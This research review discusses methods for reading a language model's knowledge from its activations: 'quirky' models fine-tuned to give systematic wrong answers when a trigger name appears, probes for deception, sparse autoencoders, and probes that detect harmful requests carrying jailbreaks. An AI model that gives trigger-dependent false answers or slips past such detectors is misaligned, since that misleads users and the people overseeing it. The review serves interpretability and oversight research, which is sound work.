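In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose answers can contradict their knowledge. Burns and colleagues had no such models. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 quirky models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic mistakes when it contains the name "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt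 accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method that had to generalise from easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the other two scores.

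That is a good result for probing, but the best method was trained on labelled answers. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15%, for an AUROC of about 0.58, when it learned from all the questions, as intended. The advantage of needing no labels is that a method can learn from questions nobody can answer, but including those questions made CCS worse here.

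CCS was also sensitive to how questions were worded. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question in a dataset had the same format. When the wording varied, it recovered none of the gap, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending each of the varied questions in the same standard way brought CCS back to 52%. More encouragingly, Mallen and colleagues found that CCS probes rarely switched to predicting Bob's false answers, whereas supervised probes on the model's later layers sometimes did.

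Bob is as artificial as the earlier Alice. A reader who dismisses the distractor experiments because real data contain no such character must name a relevant difference before counting Bob in favour of probing. One possible difference is that the quirky models learned their errors through training, while the distractor experiments put them in the prompt. Training is closer to how a real model might come to mislead people. But the fine-tuning here was light and left the truth almost as easy to read in Bob's prompts as in Alice's. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all of a model's weights, the share recovered by the best method fell from 76% to 69%, while that of CCS rose from 53% to 58%. These changes are small, and neither is much evidence about a model that has learned to deceive over a long period of training.

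### Harder tests with more natural data

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks were idealised in three ways: no feature of the data was more prominent than truth, both answers were equally common in the training data, and every question had a definite answer. They published tests that removed each of these advantages.

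Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS and PCA, they tested prompting methods that use no correct labels, such as one in which the model's own earlier answers serve as examples for later ones. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which are trained with labels on a simple task, in this case judging claims about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied to a harder one. The set-up favoured the unsupervised probes. The researchers took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified maths problems, and they used the correct answers, which a user in the target setting would not have, to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true".

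Prominent features other than truth can make methods for reading a model's knowledge from its activations less accurate. In one test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a grade-school maths problem from the GSM8K dataset. When the researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution made a difference of less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense less than 2.

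The earlier objection to inserted characters also applies to this test, because the professor is one, but it doesn't apply to two other tests. The first uses LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except the combinations of PCA probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The second test uses comments from news sites and asks whether each comment was sexually explicit. All but one of the methods gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their sexual explicitness.

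It is reasonable to doubt that a model with 8 billion parameters knows which political claims in LIAR are accurate, and if it doesn't, no method could have extracted the answer. The same doubt is less convincing for the news comments, because recognising a sexually explicit comment takes no obscure knowledge. In any case, the original positive results also came from small models.

**Imbalanced training data.** In theory, CCS should fail when one answer dominates. If every claim in the training data is false, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true. Subtracting the two averages should then remove the difference in truth along with the difference in the final word. Canavan and colleagues explain in a blog post that normalisation makes it hard for a classifier to learn to answer "no" to most questions.

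On grade-school maths, this mostly didn't happen. CCS and PCA did about as well or better when the training data contained only incorrect solutions as when the data were balanced, but they got significantly worse when all the solutions were correct. Canavan and colleagues call the good performance surprising. It is a point in favour of these methods and a reason not to discard a method on theoretical grounds alone.

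They then tested the methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. The data came from an earlier study in which GPT-4o mini played both the honest worker and the attacker. Imbalance is realistic here because a company looking for malicious behaviour will mostly have examples of harmless behaviour. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use those sequences, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

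Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because results were already poor with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to distracting features such as the length of the text. A weaker model also wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. This accidental clue should make the two kinds easier to tell apart, so it doesn't explain the poor results.

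To test methods on questions without an answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. They measured how much of the total variation in the scores came from the maths solutions. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of text in the same way, and it approaches 100% as the scores for the opinions cluster in the middle. Some methods were good at the maths, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% on this measure. One prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

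Canavan and colleagues describe some of their datasets as "not very realistic", and give the mixture of maths and politics, the least natural of their tests, as their example. The two kinds of text are so different that some methods sorted the examples by source. Those methods failed partly because of how the researchers built the test, so this failure deserves less weight than the one on news comments. The researchers still consider most of their datasets considerably more realistic than those of Farquhar and colleagues. They are also cautious about positive results, warning that a future method might do well on their benchmarks but still fail in real use, and without an answer key nobody would necessarily notice.

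The fixes tried so far have helped only a little. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues proposed grouping similar contrast pairs and normalising each group separately, to remove the effects of both the final word and features such as a character's opinion. Canavan and colleagues found that this did not improve accuracy much when a professor endorsed one of the solutions. Combining many probes, or mixing the CCS loss with labelled examples from an easy task, helped only sometimes.

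There is now some direct evidence against the defender's fallback claim that CCS usually works on natural data. Several of the failures involve no inserted text, and the success on imbalanced maths comes from one of the cleaner datasets in the study. This evidence is not conclusive, because the datasets are few and the models are old.

### Supervised probes for deception

A deception probe is meant to detect from a model's activations whether the model is misleading someone. Farquhar and colleagues originally wanted to build one by comparing what CCS found with the model's output. The alternative is to train a probe on labelled examples and hope that it works in other settings.

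Probes have had mixed results outside the setting they were trained in. The supervised probes of Mallen and colleagues carried over from Alice's truthful answers to Bob's false ones, but only if the researchers chose the layer carefully. Canavan and colleagues trained their easy-to-hard probe only on comparisons of numbers. On the malicious commands, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, which was lower than CCS achieved with balanced training data. Both studies trained probes to recognise truth, so the probes may flag honest mistakes as well as lies. Probes trained specifically on deception can also react to statements that aren't deceptive, as some did to sarcasm in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues.

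## Superposition and feature recovery on synthetic data

A probe finds only the property its designers thought to look for. A more ambitious aim is to list everything a model represents. Researchers could do this one neuron at a time if each neuron stood for one property of the input, but in large language models a single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. Elhage and colleagues used toy models in 2022 to study a possible explanation, called *superposition*. A network can give each feature its own direction in its activations, and it can fit in more directions than it has dimensions if they overlap slightly.

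### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network receives a list x of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points in each direction. The list b contains one constant, or bias, per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features that the researchers marked as important. In the synthetic data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

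With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always present, it represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it kept four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon.

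Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the network computes the following:

| Feature | True value | WᵀWx | After ReLU, no bias | After ReLU, bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
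| 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the large negative interference, and the bias removes the small positive interference. The bias also lowers the true feature's value to 0.69, but the network can partly correct this by making its directions longer.

Without the ReLU, the pentagon would do worse than storing just two features. If the five features are equally important and appear one at a time with a value of 1, storing all five without a ReLU gives an average squared error of 1.5, while keeping two and dropping three gives 0.6. Adding the ReLU lowers the pentagon's error to 0.19, and adding the bias as well lowers it to about 0.10. Elhage and colleagues found that the same network without a ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

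Sparsity matters because the trick fails when certain features appear together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, each reduces the other to 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.62. After the bias, the network outputs zero for features 1 and 3 and 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features appear together in only about 8% of inputs, so such errors are rare enough to be tolerable.

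These experiments prove that superposition can happen in a trained neural network, since one example is enough to show that something is possible. Elhage and colleagues also hypothesized that the networks used in practice are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The toy model is much weaker evidence for this, because they chose the sparsity and the number of features to match what they believed about real networks. They thought there was a good chance that the pentagons and other regular shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and wrote that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true".

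### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

If real networks do use superposition, researchers need a way to find the overlapping directions. The most popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form, it computes

z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + d

where h is the model's activation and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and each number in z is the amount of one direction in the mixture. E, c and d are also learned. Training minimises

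loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the numbers in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most of the numbers in z to zero, and λ sets its strength.

In the pentagon example, any two directions that aren't parallel can rebuild every point in the plane, so good reconstruction doesn't show which directions are the features. But when only feature 1 is present, an SAE needs feature 1 in its dictionary to rebuild the activation from a single direction. The sparsity penalty is therefore meant to lead the SAE to the true features.

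The penalty also makes the amounts too small. If the right value is 2 and λ is 1, the loss is smallest at 1.5. Several newer variants avoid this by limiting the number of active directions instead. TopK keeps only the *k* largest numbers in z for each activation, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of activations, so some can use more directions than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction. Matryoshka SAEs also require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation reasonably well without the rest.

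### The recovery test of 2022

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, first tested SAEs on synthetic data so that they would know which features the SAEs should recover. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes how they generated the data from 512 features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a mixture of about five features. Some features appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together.

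To score recovery, they took the highest cosine similarity between each planted feature and any dictionary direction, then averaged these values across features. A score of 1 means that the SAE recovered every feature exactly.

The SAE recovered almost all the planted features when the penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3, a fairly wide range, and the dictionary could be up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought that an SAE might reconstruct the data well without finding the directions that generated it. That did happen when the penalty was too low.

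So the success depended on choosing the right penalty, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true features. They also looked for signs that could be checked without that knowledge, such as SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes learning the same directions. On the synthetic data, these signs pointed to roughly the right settings. On a 31-million-parameter language model, the patterns looked quite different, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained different features.

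Conjecture did not claim that its positive result on synthetic data had transferred to language models. The report lists possible reasons for the mismatch, including too little training, noise in real activations, and features that aren't single fixed directions. It also notes that the synthetic data contained only twice as many features as dimensions. In a later comment, one of the researchers called the language-model results "underwhelming" and said he strongly suspected that too little training was the cause. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate that a model with 256 dimensions held over 100,000 features, because many people had read too much into it.

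*Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides from early 2023 by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, describes a harder synthetic test with eight features per dimension, and a much smaller language model, whose main channel had 16 dimensions instead of 256. According to *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, the plots for the synthetic data and the language model now looked much more similar. This is some evidence of transfer, but both the toy and the language model had changed, so it is hard to know which change mattered. The researchers labelled a random sample of 31 directions from the language model. Many had a clear meaning, such as Greek letters or commas after numbers, but they marked six as possibly mixing unrelated meanings.

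The synthetic result itself seems solid. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reports that another group reproduced it and mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

### Good reconstruction without recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder synthetic test, planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions with about 20 present at a time. They argued that earlier synthetic tests, including the one from 2022, made recovery too easy by planting only about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for real models often have at least 32 times as many dictionary directions as dimensions. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active directions. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with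 it.

The test used two distributions of feature frequency. In the first, every feature was equally common. In the second, which resembles the long tail researchers see in real models, a few features appeared in up to about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million.

| | Equally common features | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
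| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% recovered |

This was hard to see from *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. With equally common features, the three unsuccessful variants explained about 67% of the variance, yet BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features. With long-tailed frequencies, all the variants explained about 71%, and almost all the features they recovered were common ones.

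TopK's near-perfect score helps interpret the failures because it shows that the data with equally common features contained enough information to recover them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves an SAE less room to reconstruct the data in some other way.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), independent researcher Bal found a similar conflict between reconstruction and recovery in a much smaller toy setting. Bal trained one of Elhage and colleagues' networks to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions, and the network kept 22 of them. A TopK SAE limited to 4 active directions recovered all 22 in each of three runs. With 13, its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but it recovered only 11% of the features on average. Fewer than two features were present at a time on average, so the extra directions mostly gave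 the SAE more ways to mix them. An SAE with the original kind of sparsity penalty recovered 77% at the best of four settings.

Bal also checked whether each recovered direction becomes active when its feature is present. It never did for 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of the 22 in a badly trained one. One cause is that superposition produces pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, and Bal's score ignored the sign of the cosine. A direction could therefore count as a match for a feature that points exactly the other way, even though it is never active when that feature appears. Conjecture's test kept the sign, which avoids this mistake, but it also didn't show whether the directions were active at the right times. A high recovery score can therefore overstate success even when the true features are known exactly. Bal describes the figures as a calibration point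 for "the easy case", which is a fair description of a network with eight dimensions.

### Random baselines on real models

On a real model, researchers can't count recovered features, so they rely on indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether those measures can tell a trained SAE from one that has learned much less. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, language models with about 2 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with three partly random versions:

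- The *frozen decoder* has dictionary directions that stay at their random starting values.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* has directions that can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- The *frozen encoder* has random weights deciding which inputs activate each direction, and learns only the thresholds and the dictionary.

The table below shows explained variance, sparse probing and causal editing results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing measures how well the single best direction identifies a concept, such as a text's language. Causal editing tests whether the SAE can be used to change one fact that the model states, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

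| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had one copy of GPT-4o-mini describe what activates each direction, and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

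They summarise these results by saying that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. This slightly overstates the baselines' performance, because it takes the best of the three on each measure. Across all their models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Full training usually helps, but the gaps on sparse probing and causal editing are often small.

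The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. But tightening this constraint lowered the scores only slightly. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which cuts the reachable cosine to about 0.3, sparse probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

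*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports a related finding from an experiment that randomized the language model rather than the SAE. Common measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights.

On several of these measures, *b*, the chance of a good score without real recovery, is close to *a*. Good scores on real models are therefore weak evidence that SAEs have found the models' features, and so weak evidence that the 2022 success transferred. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

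### More realistic synthetic data

The planted features in Korznikov and colleagues' main test appeared independently, which is unrealistic because, for example, a text about a golden retriever is also about a dog. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger synthetic benchmark that includes such relationships. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features vary in frequency, and some groups of them tend to appear together. About two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent.

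Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs only 4,096 directions because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer directions than the model has features. They scored how well each direction detects its best-matching planted feature using F1, which combines the share of the direction's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances it catches (1 is perfect). The best variant, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so they recovered most of the information the SAE missed.

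A variant called Matching Pursuit, which chooses its directions one after another, reconstructed the data best but was poor at finding the planted features. As the features became more crowded, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of them got worse.

The four toy settings differ greatly in how hard they make recovery:

| | Planted features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Average number present |
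|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 2 | 5 |
| Bal | 32 (22 kept) | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 34 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Its features are fixed linear directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE variant that fails even here has "little hope" on real language models. They therefore consider it an easy toy in the sense used earlier, where failure is stronger evidence than success. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that a setting more realistic than their own data would only make recovery harder.

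The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because synthetic features can also overlap more than real ones. In the benchmark, the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 0.36. Unless real models hold vastly more than a billion features, Korznikov and colleagues' planted features overlap more than real ones do, and this part of their test may be too hard. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or degree of overlap, and that real networks may have properties no one has thought to include.

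### If the failures are only synthetic

Dismissing these SAE failures because they come from synthetic data would mean dismissing the 2022 success too, since it also came from random directions that researchers had added together. It would also remove some of the support for new SAE designs, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that nearly all work on them includes experiments on synthetic data.

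A defender could still treat the results differently on two narrower grounds. Korznikov and colleagues' data had far more overlap than the 2022 data, and their test didn't include the original SAE with its sparsity penalty, so it didn't contradict the 2022 finding about that method. Both points are fair, but accepting them makes the 2022 data look too easy, with two features per dimension and only five present at a time, and success on such data is little evidence about crowded models. The overlap objection is also weaker against the newer benchmark, where overlap is lower and the SAEs still fell well short of supervised probes.

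Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that when SAEs disappoint on real language models, people often give a different excuse, that real features may not be linear directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SAEs still make mistakes in the benchmark, where every feature is a linear direction. The excuse is also odd because the SAE's design and the 2022 test both assume that features are linear directions.

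Critics also need to apply the same standard to successes and failures. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK had no comparable advantage over its random baselines on real models, and concluded that its excellent recovery on synthetic data was "an artifact of that simplified setup". Yet they treat the other variants' failures in the same set-up as informative. Treating the results differently is consistent if the set-up is an easy test, but the high overlap makes that harder to argue. Their additional results also make TopK's success look less like an artefact. They ran the four variants on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, and TopK again recovered the planted features best. With 20 active directions, its average best cosine was 0.64, against 0.44 for JumpReLU and about 0.3 for the other two.

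Matryoshka came last of the four in those runs but had the best recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own runs. The two groups used different settings and scored recovery differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. Until someone resolves this conflict, the finding that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, on which the synthetic tests agree, is safer to trust than any ranking of the variants.

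### Signs that the toy picture transfers

Two separate claims could transfer from these toys. One is that real networks use superposition, and the other is that SAEs recover the features.

The evidence for superposition in real networks is indirect. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a network uses superposition, some of its neurons should respond to several unrelated properties. But superposition was proposed partly to explain such neurons, so they aren't an independent test of it. Superposition also fits neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error falls regularly as the model grows. The average squared cosine between two random directions is 1 divided by the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions halves the average interference. If interference causes much of a model's error, models with more dimensions should make smaller errors. Other mechanisms could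 produce the same trend, so it is only weak evidence that the toy results apply to real networks.

For SAEs, the most direct comparison is between their behaviour on synthetic data and on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several patterns that appear in both. Matryoshka SAEs find better features than their reconstruction quality would predict, and Matching Pursuit SAEs find worse ones. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, and supervised probes detect concepts better than SAEs do. An SAE allowed more active directions detects a feature more often when it is present, but also more often when it is absent. Researchers already knew of these patterns in language models, so the benchmark did not predict them, though the main ones persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied its settings.

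This similarity is a reason to take synthetic data seriously, but it mostly supports the negative results. SAEs recover features imperfectly on the synthetic data that behave most like a language model. The near-complete recovery in 2022 came from data that, by Conjecture's own comparison, did not look much like a language model's. SAEs could still be useful without recovering every true feature if the directions they find help with practical tasks on real models.

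## Sparse autoencoders on language models and practical tasks

Most of the positive results for SAEs on real language models concern whether the directions an SAE finds make sense to a reader. Researchers have also tested whether those directions help anyone do a practical task better than a simpler method would, and most of those results are negative.

### Readable features, from small models to Claude

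*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cited Conjecture's success on synthetic data as evidence that an SAE can recover the features that generated its data. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues then trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how readable each direction was with an automated procedure from OpenAI, similar to the one Korznikov and colleagues used later. GPT-4 described each direction from five passages that strongly activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the activations on another five strongly activating passages and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a useless description scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The first five directions in one dictionary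 scored between −0.11 and 0.57, with the one described as "legal terms and court case references" scoring 0.19.

The baselines were the model's original dimensions, random directions, and the components found by PCA and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers, the SAE's directions scored far higher than all of these. The advantage faded in later layers. By layer 4 the SAE was about level with ICA, and in the final layer it was barely ahead.

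Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what the model writes. They used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model has to supply a name, and edited Pythia-410M's activations to change its prediction. They needed to edit fewer SAE directions than PCA components to get the same effect. But the SAEs lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it has for the next piece of text, from 25 to 40.

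In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer language model, which they called a testbed. They trained SAEs on the activations of its 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions. One of the researchers rated the interpretability of directions and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even guess what it represented. The median direction scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In another test, Claude was given a description of a direction or neuron and predicted which words or word fragments it would make the model more likely to write. Claude was right 74% of the time for directions and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

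One direction responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text that activated this direction, and 98% when the activation was strong. Bricken and colleagues also tried *steering*, changing a model's activations to change what it writes. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the Arabic direction at its highest observed value, and let the model continue. They report that fixing directions in this way produced text that matched the directions' descriptions. They admit that they chose the directions in their detailed case studies for ease of analysis.

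A one-layer model is a toy in one important respect, because its features affect the output almost directly. Bricken and colleagues warned that their results might therefore not generalise to deeper models, but were reassured that others had found interpretable features in them. Cunningham and colleagues' results are only partly reassuring, because their SAEs' advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer.

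*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs at a much larger scale, training them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The largest dictionary had about 34 million directions, but 65% of them never became active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text, leaving about 12 million that did. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

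Some directions responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text. Others responded to deception, power-seeking or security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues report that the directions also influence the model's behaviour, but they caution against reading too much into one for lying, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. To check that directions matched their descriptions, they chose four with straightforward meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating examples for each. The strongest examples all fitted the descriptions. The researchers separately compared randomly sampled directions with neurons.

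The finding that SAEs produce readable directions transferred from very small models to a commercial one. But none of this work showed that SAEs are the best method for a task that people outside interpretability research would want done. The main baseline was the model's own neurons, which researchers already knew were hard to read.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to find such a use. They had invested heavily in SAEs and released a large collection of them for Google's Gemma models. In a 2025 blog post, they reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something possible that wasn't before.

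Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful user requests, including those that contain a *jailbreak*, a text designed to get round a model's safety training. They used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE directions to avoid this, and so work better on unfamiliar data.

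They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and then tested them on 3,850 examples from different sources:

| | Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | One set of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions | A different set of harmful requests, harmless requests that look toxic, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including two role-play prompts | Two others |
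| Instructions that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms for its key words |

The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on its training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe using a single SAE direction could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 directions fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

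The researchers also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data. The reconstructions apparently lacked some of the information the probes needed to generalise.

The ordinary probe was already nearly perfect, so no method could have beaten it. But Smith and colleagues were also willing to count it as a success if SAEs came close while working in a different way. The size of the gap therefore matters more than the fact that SAEs lost.

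A better objection, which Smith and colleagues raise themselves, is that SAEs helped improve the ordinary probe they were compared with. While preparing the data, the team noticed that an SAE direction for question marks was very good at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues, which kept the ordinary probe from learning them. They think they could probably have found these clues in other ways given more time.

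The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They didn't say SAEs were useless, and they said the probing result alone would not have changed their plans.

### Testing SAEs on 113 datasets

A single task might be a bad match for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They mostly used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and repeated the main tests on two other models.

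They tested how much a practitioner would gain by adding SAEs to the methods already available. They trained five standard kinds of classifier on the model's activations, chose the best one using validation data, and measured its performance on test data. They then added probes based on 16 or 128 SAE directions to the candidates and repeated the process. Any improvement in the test score counted as the benefit of adding SAEs.

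Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to lose when there was plenty of clean data, and they did. The researchers therefore looked for a benefit in four situations where an ordinary probe might struggle:

- very little training data, down to two examples
- one answer far more common than the other
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test data from a different source than the training data

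SAEs outperformed the other methods on some datasets, but adding them to those methods gave no consistent improvement in any of the four situations. Newer SAE designs weren't significantly better than older ones.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post by Kantamneni and Engels, describes how several early successes shrank or disappeared. SAEs seemed to win on some datasets with many wrong labels, but only when the researchers picked the winning method using test results. They couldn't reliably pick it using validation data. In another experiment, they let the SAE probes use the whole text instead of only its last position, and the probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that could also use the whole text.

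This is unusually good evidence that a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is, because the same people obtained the promising results and then found that the weak baseline explained them. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", so they were not looking for a failure.

The two studies are not independent, however. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on the same model and the same collection of SAEs. An unusually poor collection could have affected both results. Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' negative results on steering and on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and a study by Apollo Research in which ordinary probes detected deception better than SAE probes. They cite one exception, in which Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting the misuse of biology. That advantage came from using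 information from the whole text, so it might shrink against a stronger baseline, as it did for Kantamneni and Engels.

One commenter on the blog post objected that the experiments used the same layer of the model for every dataset, the one that was best on average for the baselines. If a concept isn't clearly represented in that layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues, which a probe limited to a few SAE directions can't do. Someone replied that this was a fair point but doubted it would make much difference. Testing each method on several layers would show whether it does.

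### Do the failures show the limits of SAEs or of interpretability?

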